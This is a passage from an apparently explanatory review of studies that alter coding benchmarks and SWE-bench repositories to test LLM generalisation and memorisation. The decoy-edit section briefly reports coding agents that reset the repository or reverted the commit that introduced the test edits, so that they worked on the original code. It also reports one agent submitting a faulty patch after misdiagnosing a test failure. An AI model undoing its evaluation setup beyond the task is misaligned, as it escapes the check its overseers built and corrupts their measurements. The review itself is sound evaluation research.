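| The same, plus altered tasks | 78.2 | 60.0 | 18.2 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Magicoder | 48.8 | 43.4 | 5.4 | 11 |
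| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, Evol-Instruct plus altered tasks | 52.8 | 44.5 | 8.3 | 16 |

The training raised scores on the altered problems by 0.9 to 1.4 points, or about two problems out of 186. It raised scores on the original problems by more, so the gap widened in all three comparisons. These figures fit better with a general improvement in programming than with greater sensitivity to detail, which is how the team interprets the gain on CTF-Code. The improvement also appeared on other benchmarks, such as LiveCodeBench, where the DeepSeek model scored 21.4 percent, compared with 19.2 for Magicoder.

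### One question with a hundred values

EvoEval and CTF-Code start from published problems that models may have memorised. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, avoided this by writing 60 question templates from scratch. One template is for a function that adds up the even numbers between two given positions in a list, including both ends. They filled each template with 100 sets of values to make the 6,000 questions of the Turbulence benchmark. Each set of values requires a different program, but the questions from one template should be about equally difficult.

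The tests change with the values. Each program must pass a fixed set of tests and then match a reference solution on randomly generated inputs. Two experienced programmers solved one question from every template, and the team used their answers to reword ten templates and correct ten sets of tests.

Honarvar and colleagues asked 22 models every question five times at each of two temperatures, which produced 1.32 million answers. They then sorted the 60 templates into four groups for each model. The table gives the number of templates in each group for four of the models:

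| Model and temperature | All answers correct | Every value solved, but not every time | Some values never solved | No correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero | 26 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, default | 13 | 26 | 19 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, zero | 27 | 3 | 27 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default | 18 | 11 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, zero | 25 | 2 | 28 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, default | 12 | 19 | 27 | 2 |
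| CodeGemma 7B, zero | 1 | 0 | 47 | 12 |
| CodeGemma 7B, default | 0 | 6 | 52 | 2 |

Even the best of these 2024 models had about 20 templates that they solved in all five attempts with some values and failed in all five with others. The task in one template is to count the submatrices of a matrix that contain a given number of integers. At its default temperature, Llama 3.1 405B wrote five correct programs when the number was 107 and five wrong ones when it was 111. One of the wrong programs counted only the non-zero entries, a mistake with no obvious connection to 111.

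Five failures in a row don't prove that there is anything special about a value, because each template has 100 values and therefore 100 chances for a run of bad luck. Suppose a model has the same 60 percent chance of solving every question from a template. The probability that at least one value fails all five times is

$$1-\left(1-0.4^5\right)^{100}\approx 0.64$$

With an 80 percent chance of solving each question, the probability is only 3 percent. Chance can therefore explain many of these cases on templates that are fairly hard for a model, but few on those it nearly always solves. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the problem, because the five answers are then often nearly identical and a single mistake can count five times. Running the suspect values many more times, with small changes in wording, would show which failures are stable.

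Some values also make a question harder than others do. Honarvar and colleagues deliberately included edge cases, such as a request for all the elements between index 0 and index 1, excluding both. The correct program always returns an empty list because no elements lie between them, but a model could easily misinterpret the request. Still, the benchmark shows that models can fail on one of several closely related questions when they have no published seed solution to rely on.

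### Five kinds of variant in UniCode

UniCode, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers a wider range of changes to contest problems. Zheng and colleagues use the longest increasing subsequence to illustrate the first four kinds:

| Kind of variant | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | The setting, names or irrelevant details | Find the longest growth period in stock prices |
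| Rule | One rule or boundary condition | Allow equal numbers to follow each other |
| Efficiency | The size of the input | Handle a list of 100,000 numbers |
| Sequential | The number of steps, which the program must chain together | Find the longest subsequence that rises and then falls |
| Concept fusion | The combination of ideas, taken from different problems | Form a palindrome in which odd and even numbers alternate |

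Only the narrative variants preserve the meaning of the seed problem. A story about a "growth period" must still make clear that days can be skipped, as in a subsequence, because the phrase suggests consecutive days.

Efficiency variants keep the question but rule out slow solutions. A simple method for finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list takes steps proportional to the square of the list's length. For 100,000 numbers, that is about 10 billion steps, or 100 seconds at 100 million steps per second. A faster method takes fewer than 2 million steps.

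The variants are new, so they have no human solutions to supply the expected outputs. Zheng and colleagues have a language model write a brute-force program, which is slow because it tries every possibility but is relatively easy to get right. They run it on small inputs and keep only the faster programs, also written by language models, that produce the same outputs. They then run these programs on large inputs and take the output that more than half of them produce as the expected answer. If there is no majority, another model chooses between the two most common outputs, and the team discards the input if that model can't decide. Each problem has 50 test inputs: 20 random ones, 20 meant to expose slow or carelessly written programs, and 10 edge cases.

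The team checked this method on 80 human-written problems, each with about 200 known right and wrong solutions. The generated tests accepted 94.5 percent of the correct programs and rejected 86.0 percent of the wrong ones. A majority vote without the brute-force filter accepted only 86.7 percent of the correct programs, probably because the faster programs often had the same mistake. If these rates carried over to the variants, a model that solved every problem would still score about 94.5 percent, so faulty tests alone couldn't explain a drop of 30 percent. But the rates may be worse on newly invented problems, where an unclear statement could lead to the same error in every program.

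Five experienced competitive programmers also reviewed 113 of the 492 problems in UniCode's main collection and judged all but two (98.2 percent) valid. Faults were more common among the problems no model solved. The team examined 115 of those and removed nine.

One of the paper's example problems still allows inputs that have no correct output. It merges a problem about choosing two separate periods of a king's reign with one about a journey, so that a traveller must recruit in two separate stretches of districts with at least *K* districts between them. In the seed problem, *K* + 2 could not exceed the number of years, which guaranteed enough room. The new problem requires only that *K* be smaller than the number of districts. With five districts and *K* = 4, the two stretches and the gap would need at least six districts, so no valid choice exists.

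### What lowered the scores

Zheng and colleagues made 132 variants of LiveCodeBench problems from 2023 and early 2024 to measure the drop. Performance fell by an average of 31.2 percent, though it is unclear from the paper whether this means percentage points or a relative drop. Some models withstood the narrative changes, but every model did worse when the logic changed. Both kinds of variant reword the problem, so unfamiliar wording can't explain the difference between them.

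The largest losses came from sequential variants and concept fusion. Google's Gemma 3 27B solved 1.3 percent of the sequential variants. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the strongest models tested, did worst on efficiency variants, where its score fell by 37 percent. If the 132 problems were evenly divided, each kind of variant had about 26, and a score near 50 percent would have a standard error of about 10 points. The broad pattern across models is therefore more reliable than the exact drop for one model on one kind.

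The team's choice of seed problems probably exaggerates the drop, because models had previously done well on them. When the team altered the variants again to make 68 second-generation problems, scores fell by another 7.9 percent on average, much less than the first time. The team suggests that the first change had already removed the benefit of memorised solutions. But selection could also explain the smaller second drop, because only the first comparison started from problems that models were known to do well on.

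### Examples of seed regression

Zheng and colleagues describe seed regression as a recurring failure, but they give only examples, without a rate. One example merges two seeds. The first is to decide whether a string can form a palindrome after *k* characters are removed, and the second is about lists in which odd and even numbers alternate. In the new problem, the program must remove exactly *k* numbers so that the rest can form a palindrome with alternating odd and even numbers. GPT-4o and a Gemini model wrote programs that only checked whether the counts of odd and even values were suitable.

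The model seems more likely to have missed a requirement than to have reproduced a seed solution. For the list [1, 2, 3] with nothing removed, a program that only counts odd and even values would output yes, because the values alternate between odd and even. The correct output is no, because three different numbers can't form a palindrome. A solution to the palindrome seed would also output no, so the model hasn't simply reproduced that solution.

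The second example is closer to seed regression. In the seed problem, the program must find the subset with the largest product from a list of at most 13 numbers. The new problem requires exactly *K* numbers and allows lists of up to 200. Programs from a Qwen model and a Llama model followed the new rule of picking exactly *K* numbers, but still tried every combination. This is feasible for 13 numbers, which have 8,191 non-empty subsets, but not for 200, since there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to choose 100 of them. The models may have reproduced a memorized brute-force method from the seed problem, or failed to find a faster one.

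The paper's error analysis doesn't show how often failed programs would have solved the seed problem. A language model sorted the failures only by type of error, such as choosing the wrong type of algorithm, making a logical mistake or using a method that was too slow. Results from repeated attempts suggest that many failures were not due to a fixed, memorised answer. On the main collection, o4-mini solved 66.1 percent of problems on its first attempt and 83.5 percent within ten, so it could solve about half of the problems it first failed.

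### Recall or added difficulty

Combining problems lowers scores even if a model has memorized nothing. A model that solves each of two problems 80 percent of the time would solve both in one program only 64 percent of the time if its errors were independent. UniCode also prompts the generating model for "a difficult and original question" when combining problems, so added difficulty was part of the design. In EvoEval, GPT-4 had solved both original problems for 93 of the 100 combinations, but it solved only 50 of those 93. When Xia and colleagues simply passed the output of one problem to the next, GPT-4 solved 75 percent of the pairs whose parts it had solved separately.

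They also tried the reverse, splitting 50 HumanEval problems into two easier parts each. GPT-4 had solved 47 of the whole problems but solved both parts of only 37 of those 47. The team suggests this could be a sign of memorisation, but requiring both parts to be correct makes the result look worse than it is. GPT-4 solved 87 of the 100 parts, compared with 94 percent of the whole problems, a difference small enough to be chance. The other seven models all solved a larger share of the parts than of the whole problems, as expected if the parts were easier.

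A more direct check for recall is to run each failed program on the seed problem's tests. If it passes them all, the model has written a solution to the seed. De Bosschere and colleagues did something similar when they reran failed programs with ordinary NumPy. The check works well for rule changes, but not for efficiency variants, because any correct but slow program will pass the seed's smaller tests whether the model remembered it or worked it out. It also fails for most combined problems, whose inputs have a different format from either seed's. CTF-Code suits this check because most of its pairs use the same inputs, and the fraction of failures that reproduce the seed's outputs would give the missing rate.

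A wrong answer that matches the seed solution still doesn't prove that the model memorised the seed. A person who had never seen the card problem could overlook the word "adjacent" and write the same program. To separate careless reading from recall, researchers could make the same kinds of edit to problems of similar difficulty published before and after a model's training cutoff. If the model gives the seed solution much more often on the older problems, careless reading and added difficulty are unlikely to explain the difference.

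## Renamed and rewritten code in SWE-bench repositories

A SWE-bench task gives an experimenter a whole codebase to alter, whereas a HumanEval prompt has only a few lines. The agent sees only the parts of the codebase it opens, and it relies on names to get from the issue to the file with the faulty code. An experimenter can rename files, classes and functions, reorder the definitions in a file, rewrite logic in an equivalent form, or add code that never runs but turns up in searches. These edits preserve the meaning of the task but can make the faulty code much harder to find.

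The projects in SWE-bench are also well known. A model trained on Django, the Python web framework, may know where the form-handling code is before opening a file. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites tests from *The SWE-Bench Illusion* in which models reproduced SWE-bench's human fixes far more often than comparable code from elsewhere. Changing the names in a repository could expose this kind of memory, but it could also remove information that any newcomer to the project would use.

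### Four levels of change in SchrodingerRepo

SchrodingerRepo is the framework that Chen and colleagues built for *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. It alters SWE-bench tasks at four levels, separately or together.

Level 1 rewords the issue and changes the order of its information.

Level 2 renames the project's own files, modules, classes and functions. It splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently throughout the project, so Django's QuerySet becomes LedgerSuite and other names containing "Query" now contain "Ledger". Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same. A translator converts everything the agent reads, including the issue, into the new names and converts the agent's commands and edits back, so the files on disk keep their original names at this level.

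Level 3 reorders the functions, classes and methods within a file, except where one definition needs another to come first. At Level 4, a model rewrites the code around the bug but leaves the bug in place. To save computing time, the team applied Level 3 only to the files that the human fix changes, and Level 4 only to the relevant passages in those files.

When the agent finishes, the framework combines the differences between each changed file and its original into one patch, which the usual tests then check. The patch includes the reordered and rewritten code as well as the agent's fix. This shouldn't affect the result, because the reordering and rewriting preserve the program's behaviour.

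The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues that each model resolved:

| Model | Original | Reworded issue | Renamed | Reordered | Rewritten | All four | Extra actions with all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 116% |
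| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 | 81% |

With all four changes, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini's score fell the most, but its drop is not comparable with the others because the team ran that model on only 300 issues, chosen for the strongest signs of contamination. Human experts had looked for these signs by showing the models each issue piece by piece, without the code, and noting when a model recalled a file, the logic of the fix or the patch itself. Every model showed clear recall on more than 65 percent of the issues.

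Rewording the issue had almost no effect on scores, but renaming alone lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 points. For DeepSeek, this drop was as large as the loss under all four changes. For GPT 5.1 it was most of that loss, and for GPT-5.4-mini a little over half.

The effects of reordering and rewriting are less certain. These changes lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and the paper marks three of the six drops as significant. It describes each altered score as an average over three differently altered copies, but every score in the first three rows corresponds to a whole number of issues out of 500. An average of three runs would give a whole number only about a third of the time, so these scores may come from single runs. By the estimate cited earlier from Bjarnason and colleagues' data, detecting a difference of 2 points takes about nine runs.

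The agents also worked much longer in the altered repositories. Chen and colleagues sorted the extra actions of two models by type and found that more than 80 percent involved finding and inspecting code rather than editing or testing it. GPT-5.4-mini mostly did more searching and reading, while DeepSeek often ran small pieces of code to see what they did. Chen and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's tendency to explore protected its score. However, Gemini took about as many actions as DeepSeek and its score fell the most, though it was tested on a different set of issues.

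On one Django issue, for example, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the altered version to arrive at the same patch. Django was overwriting user-defined methods with names like get_FOO_display. In the original repository, the agent searched for names of this form and soon found the faulty line. In the altered version, the methods had names like render_FOO_label, and the folder django/db/models had become storage_engine/object_models. There, the agent listed folders, searched the tests, examined configuration files and built a small reproduction of the bug.

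### Lost familiarity or lost meaning

Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the loss of familiar cues, but Level 2 also removes useful information. A programmer who has never used Django can guess that a QuerySet relates to database queries, whereas LedgerSuite suggests accounting. Le and colleagues' experiments with obscured names showed how much of a program's purpose is recorded only in its names. A human newcomer would probably also find the bug faster with the original names.

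The translator may also make the task harder. It converts back only the names that have already come up in the run, so an agent that has seen ledger.py and sensibly looks for test_ledger.py might find nothing. Renaming also lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score from 70.4 to 66.4 on 144 questions about three other repositories. Answering those questions doesn't require a patch, so errors in converting patches are unlikely to explain the whole effect. DeepSeek's score on the same questions fell by less than half a point.

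*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that remembered names can interfere with new ones. The team asked models to update a program for a new version of Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The models could not see the program's files, so they had to rely on memory. In 32 of 36 trials, they passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After the team renamed the library's functions and classes, the models passed the same 24 tests, mostly of ordinary application code, in 66 of 70 trials. Because the models could not look up the new names, the drop shows how much they knew about Pydantic rather than how badly renaming would affect an agent that can read the code.

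In a further 52 trials, the team supplied the new names and counted how often agents used them correctly. Agents got 30 percent right with five names changed and 18 percent with ten. The share of names for which an agent used both the old and the new form rose from 8 to 35 percent. This is close to seed regression and resembles what De Bosschere and colleagues saw with their altered versions of NumPy.

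*Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 25 Java tasks after renaming about 900 identifiers in each. Some versions of the tasks also had restructured control flow and reordered methods. The study found no general drop in success rates. Both agents tended to explore more in the altered code, but Claude Code's success rate went up. Results varied so much between identical runs that the study could easily have missed a moderate drop.

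The choice of new names may explain much of the difference between Drăgoi's results and SchrodingerRepo's. Drăgoi had GPT-5 mini suggest names close in meaning to the old ones, based on what each class or method did. If such names do little harm and names like LedgerSuite do a lot, a name's meaning matters more than its familiarity. But the two studies also used different agents and programming languages, and models are probably less familiar with Drăgoi's two Java projects than with Django. A direct test would take the same SWE-bench issues and replace the familiar names with synonyms in one version and unrelated words in another, so that only the second version removes their meaning.

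### The control on newer issues

Chen and colleagues checked whether their changes simply make tasks harder by applying them to issues that GPT-5.4-mini could not have seen in training. They used 110 issues, all newer than the model, from the March 2026 edition of SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent GitHub issues. The model resolved 19 issues (17.27 percent) both before and after the four changes. The team concludes that the changes remove familiar cues and don't make the tasks intrinsically harder.

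This result is weaker than it looks because the model resolved so few issues in the first place. GPT-5.4-mini's relative drop on SWE-bench Verified was 24 percent, which here would be a loss of only four or five issues. Suppose ten of the 110 issues would change between pass and fail if the agent ran twice on the same code. The difference between two runs would then have a standard error of √10, or about 3.2 issues, so a true loss of four or five would often go unnoticed. At that rate of random change, the experiment would have needed roughly 400 issues for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 24 percent relative drop.

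The average number of actions is better evidence for the team's view. It rose by 8 percent on the newer issues, compared with 76 percent on Verified. This average includes every issue, so it doesn't depend on 19 successes. One would expect this gap if the model was already familiar with the SWE-bench projects.

However, the newer issues also come from a different mix of projects, and the model failed most of them even with the original names. If those names were less helpful, replacing them would slow the agent down less. A new issue can also belong to an old project whose code the model has seen. Chen and colleagues found that the extra work was greater in long-established, widely used projects, which fits the familiarity explanation, although such projects also tend to be larger.

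The control covers only one model and leaves out DeepSeek-v4-Flash. DeepSeek-v4-Flash resolved far more of the Verified issues than that model did, so it would probably have resolved more of the newer ones too and made the test more sensitive.

### Smaller edits and decoy code

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud and colleagues changed the form of the code and renamed only some local variables, usually to synonyms. Some of their 14 kinds of edit are ordinary refactoring, such as swapping the two branches of an if statement and reversing its condition. Others are deliberately odd, such as wrapping a block in a condition that is always true or splitting a piece of text into two joined parts. They applied three randomly chosen kinds of edit to each altered copy of a repository, always including the files that needed fixing if the edits could apply there. The edits targeted about 7 percent of the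 lines of code in a typical task.

Two of the 14 edits add decoys. A language model picks out method names and pieces of text mentioned in the issue. The edit then adds either a do-nothing method with one of those names or a line that stores the text in a variable the program never uses. A decoy appears in search results but, unlike the false suggestions in XYEval, contains no claim about the cause of the bug.

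Decoys can work because agents rely heavily on grep, a command that lists every line containing given text. In a pilot on 20 SWE-bench tasks, *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) found that an agent usually stuck with grep even when it had a tool for tracing which functions call which. In one of Mahmud and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a keyword from the issue, and several planted lines misled it.

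Agents sometimes noticed the tampering. Early versions with many decoys often led them to reset the repository, so the team limited each decoy to ten files besides those that needed fixing. Even then, an agent running MiniMax M2.5 saw in the project's history that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and reverted that commit. Such a run tests the original repository, so the reported drops in performance may understate the effect of the edits. In another run, Kimi K2.5 wrongly blamed a failed test on a split string and submitted its faulty patch without fixing the real error.

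The experiment covered 28 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-Bench Pro. Four models each worked in two scaffolds, giving 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Over 20 paired runs per issue, the average resolve rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations. Six of those falls were statistically significant, whereas fewer than one would be expected if the edits had no effect. The largest fall was 6.7 percentage points, and the average across all 16 combinations was 2.2 points.

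Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest average fall in resolve rate after the edits, 6.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro. More than two thirds of that fall came from three issues, on which it lost 50, 40 and 35 points. There were also large gains, such as MiniMax's 55-point rise on one issue from seaborn, a plotting library.

The published averages don't show how much the decoys lowered the resolve rate. Each altered copy received three kinds of edit drawn from 14, so about 40 percent of the copies would include at least one of the two decoy edits. Even if decoys caused the entire average fall of 2.2 points, they would lower the resolve rate by only about 5.5 points in the copies that contained them.

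The position of irrelevant material may matter more than its amount. When Mohammadi and colleagues added unrelated documents to a repository as separate files, Claude Code still succeeded in two of three runs and Codex in all three. When they put irrelevant code inside the files that the agents had to edit, Claude Code succeeded in one of six runs and Codex in two of six. There were too few runs to prove the point, but an agent can leave a separate document unopened, whereas it has to read the file it is fixing.

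As in SchrodingerRepo, the edits also made successful runs more expensive. On Verified, runs in which the agent resolved the issue cost 4 to 23 percent more in all eight combinations.

### Dependence on the scaffold

Of the two scaffolds in *A Jagged Frontier*, mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and keeps one continuous record of the run, while OpenCode has separate tools for searching, reading and editing, and can hand parts of the job to subagents. On Verified, the four models lost an average of 1.3 points with mini-SWE-agent and 1.9 with OpenCode. On Pro, they lost 1.9 and 3.7 points. The paper concludes that the simpler scaffold is consistently more robust. The difference of about half a point on Verified could easily be chance, but the larger one on Pro is more suggestive of a real effect.

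Which models lost the most points depended on the scaffold. On Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent, the least of the four models, but 5.5 with OpenCode, the most. MiniMax lost 2.7 points with mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 with OpenCode. On Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 had the study's largest drop with mini-SWE-agent but the smallest of the four models with OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues call this a jagged frontier and argue that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and codebase rather than of the model alone.

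Some of this reshuffling is probably chance. When the typical fall is about 2 points, four equally robust models would change places from one test to the next. The paper gives an uncertainty range for each fall, but showing that the scaffold changes a model's robustness would require a range for the difference between falls. Qwen's difference of 5.3 points is large enough to be worth testing again. The ranking by resolve rate was much more stable. It stayed the same after the edits in three of the four pairings of scaffold and benchmark, and in the fourth, two nearly tied models swapped places.

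### Hidden targets and look-alike files

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMirage*, made larger changes to how the code in SWE-bench Verified is arranged. They applied three edits around the files that needed fixing:

- They routed imports of outside modules through a chain of four extra files.
- They renamed the file that needed fixing, put a folder with its old name in its place to load the renamed file, and added nearby fakes that looked almost the same.
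- They moved constants, such as fixed numbers, out of the code and into separate data files.

The program never runs the fakes, so an agent that edits one doesn't change the program's behavior and fails the tests. To check that the tasks were still solvable, the team applied the human fix, made the three edits and confirmed that the required tests passed.

All eight models resolved fewer issues after the edits:

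| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Relative drop (%) | Files read, original | Files read, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 | 18.2 | 53 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 49.0 | 25 | 2.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6 | 54.4 | 23 | 17.3 | 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2 | 63.2 | 16 | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0 | 52.0 | 26 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 78.2 | 65.4 | 16 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
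| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2 | 42.6 | 38 | 4.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8 | 53.4 | 21 | 2.5 | 11.9 |

The average resolve rate fell from 66.8 percent on the original repositories to 49.8 percent on the altered ones, and each kind of edit lowered scores by itself. Agents often needed little of the original code. GPT-5 opened just one file in 54 percent of the issues it resolved there. The average number of files read rose from 4.8 to 13.2 in the altered repositories, partly because the edits spread the same information over more files.

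Li and colleagues deliberately made the altered tasks harder by requiring agents to gather information from several files. A human programmer would also take longer to trace four extra imports or tell a real file from a near copy. The lower scores are therefore not evidence of memorisation, and Li and colleagues don't present them as such. The results show that agents that do well on SWE-bench Verified often struggle when the relevant code is scattered.

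The paper's summary also reports a much larger fall, from 66.8 to 25.3 percent, but the two figures are based on different tasks. Only a minority of the tasks behind the second figure still require the agent to fix the original issue. In the others, the agent must restore a missing link in an import chain, identify the real file among the fakes, or recover the labels of missing constants.

Agents did much better on these tasks when they were given a description of the new layout. They were told that the repository contained renamed files, fakes and import chains, but not which file was which. With this description, GPT-5's success rate at restoring import chains rose from 11 to 82 percent. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from working out a layout that few real projects would use.

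### Why the falls differ in size

SchrodingerRepo found larger losses than *A Jagged Frontier* mostly because it renamed more of the code. Reordering and rewriting code in SchrodingerRepo lowered scores by 2.0 points on average, close to the 2.2 points in *A Jagged Frontier*, where the edits changed few names. Scores fell much more when SchrodingerRepo changed names throughout the project.

The scaffold can't explain this gap, because SchrodingerRepo and *RepoMirage* (Li and colleagues) both used mini-SWE-agent. In Mahmud and colleagues' tests, mini-SWE-agent's performance dropped less than OpenCode's.

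The choice of issues probably contributes. Mahmud and colleagues used issues that Claude Opus 4.5 had already resolved, and the agents resolved an average of 76 to 89 percent of them unaltered, depending on the scaffold and benchmark. An agent that resolves an issue almost every time can often still resolve it after a small disturbance. SchrodingerRepo used all 500 Verified issues for three of its models, which resolved between 45 and 73 percent of them, so more of the issues were probably borderline. Gemini's 300 issues were selected for contamination, which would have made its fall even larger if it resolves issues partly from memory.

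Stronger models tended to lose a smaller share of their score when the changes were large. In Li and colleagues' results, the two models with the highest original scores had the smallest relative drops, and the weakest model had the largest. In SchrodingerRepo, DeepSeek had the highest original score and lost 8 percent of it, while GPT 5.1 lost 19 percent and GPT-5.4-mini lost 24 percent. Claude Opus 4.5 is an exception in *A Jagged Frontier*, where it fell 6.7 points, but most of that drop came from three issues.

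A separate paper also called *RepoMirage*, subtitled *Do Code Agents Really Understand Repository Structures?*, altered both the prompts and the repository structure for 158 issues from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, an older model, did far worse, with its resolve rate falling from 32.9 percent (52 issues) to 7.6 percent (12 issues).

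## What a fall in score can and cannot show about memorisation

GPT-4o's fall from 52 resolved issues to 12 shows that altering prompts and repositories can do great harm, but it doesn't show why. The model may have lost the cues that let it recall stored solutions, or the tasks may simply have become harder. Six explanations can account for a lower score after a perturbation, and each predicts something that a researcher can look for:

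| Possible cause | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Recall of a stored solution | The failed program solves the seed problem, and this happens far more often on problems published before the model's training cutoff than on later ones |
| Weak filtering | Irrelevant material turns up in the program or the reasoning, and the score recovers when the prompt says which text to ignore |
| Added difficulty | Programmers who have seen neither version also do worse on the altered one, and models lose as much on new problems as on old ones |
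| Faulty item | A program that does what the prompt asks fails the tests, or careful readers disagree about what the prompt asks |
| Deference to the user | A false statement does more harm in a user's message than in an unsigned comment, and the model's own diagnosis was right before it read the statement |
| Chance | The loss shrinks or disappears when the researchers run both versions many times, without keeping only the problems solved on a first run |

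In practice, the first explanations to check are chance and faulty items, because either can produce the same fall in score as the other four. Recall and added difficulty are the hardest to tell apart, since both would lower the score when a problem changes. Experiments designed to detect memorisation therefore try to vary the model's exposure to a problem while keeping its difficulty about the same.

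### Problems garbled beyond reading

In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) tested five models on LeetCode problems that they had damaged far more than an ordinary study of typos would. They used 20 problems from about 2015 and 20 from March 2025, when all five models had already been released. They damaged each problem in three separate ways, by adding typos, deleting random words or cutting off the end, at ten levels from 0.1 to 1.

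At level 0.3, scores fell by a relative 5 percent on the old problems and 49 percent on the new ones. At the three highest levels, the models solved the old problems in 122 of 900 attempts and the new problems in none of 900. All five models wrote a correct program from the fragment "Given a signed 32-bit integ", the start of a well-known problem called Reverse Integer.

The new problems were also harder. With undamaged text, the models solved an average of 61 percent of the old problems and 33 percent of the new ones. This difference can't easily explain why the models solved none of the new problems at the highest levels of damage. If they had kept the same share of their original score on the new problems as on the old ones, they would have succeeded in about 65 of the 900 attempts instead of none. But the samples are small, and a few very famous problems could account for many of the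 122 successes on the old problems.

The fragment about a 32-bit integer doesn't state the task, so the models must have recognised the problem. They could have solved it without recalling the solution, because reversing the digits of a number is easy once the task is known. A programmer who had practised on LeetCode might do the same. Sendyka and colleagues asked four researchers which damaged problems they thought they could understand, and none believed they could understand a coding problem damaged beyond level 0.5. But the researchers didn't try to write any programs.

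Two further tests show how models can mistake one problem for another. One was based on a famous LeetCode problem that asks for the median of two sorted arrays combined. The new problem used similar wording but asked for the separate medians of two unsorted arrays, and all five models returned the program for the famous problem. This looks like seed regression, although the new text included an unfinished sentence about running time and could be read as a damaged copy of the original.

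The second test avoids that ambiguity. It asks which of two sorted arrays, joined end to end, has more elements. All five models solved it with clean text. When the team garbled the text, three models answered the median problem instead, and none answered the actual one. A familiar problem is a reasonable guess when most of the text is unreadable, so this failure shows a strong tendency to assume a known problem rather than an inability to solve new ones.

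### Models trained on the test

Only the developers know exactly what most models were trained on, so it is hard to check whether a test for contamination works. In *DyCodeEval*, Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) therefore controlled the contamination themselves, training three small open models on anywhere from none to all of the problems in HumanEval or MBPP. They then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each problem a new setting that called for the same program. For example, a task to split a string into words became a task to extract keywords from a social-media post.

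The table shows the percentage of problems that two of the models each solved within three attempts. Each attempt at a rewritten problem used a different version of it.

| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22 | 17 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the benchmark | 82 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35 | 31 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained on the benchmark | 88 | 24 |

Training on the benchmark widened the gap between scores on the original and rewritten problems from 5 to 69 points for the smaller model and from 4 to 64 for the larger. Here we know memorisation caused the difference. The rewritten problems had the same solutions as the originals, so a model that recognised them would have passed. The models had apparently learned to connect each solution with one particular wording of the problem.

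The gaps of 4 and 5 points before training are an estimate of how much the rewriting itself lowers scores. Faulty items may account for part of that drop, since a manual check found only about 95 percent of Claude's rewrites consistent with their seed problems. Missing examples may also contribute, because the rewriting instructions told Claude to leave worked examples out of the new description, and HumanEval problems normally include them.

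DyCodeEval shows that rewriting can expose this narrow kind of memory, but not that it exposes every kind. The models were small, and their training concentrated on a few hundred problems. A large model may have seen the same HumanEval problem in tutorials, translations and forum posts, and could have learned to recognise it in many forms. A wide gap is therefore good evidence of memorisation, but a narrow gap is much weaker evidence that a model has not memorised the problems.

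Chen and colleagues also applied the test to public models without knowing whether they had seen the problems before. Scores on the original and rewritten problems mostly lay along a straight line, but Qwen2.5-Coder 7B fell outside the 95 percent range on both HumanEval and MBPP. They suggest it may be contaminated. With about fifteen models, one could easily fall outside the range on one benchmark by chance. Falling outside on both is more suspicious, though a model that handles long, story-like prompts badly would also fall outside on both.

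### Wrong answers that resemble the old solution

A meaning-changing perturbation allows a closer look at the failed programs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, had GPT-5 change one element of a problem's reference solution and write a matching description. They did this for 378 MBPP problems and for the 1,140 problems of BigCodeBench, a harder suite of Python functions. They then combined two measurements into a Harmful Memorization Index:

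$$\text{HMI}=\text{Sim}\times\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}}\right)$$

The index multiplies the relative drop in score by Sim, the average similarity (from 0 to 1) between the model's answers to the altered problems and the original reference solutions. It is high only when the score falls and the answers still resemble the original solutions. A large drop with answers that do not resemble them suggests a general failure rather than memorisation.

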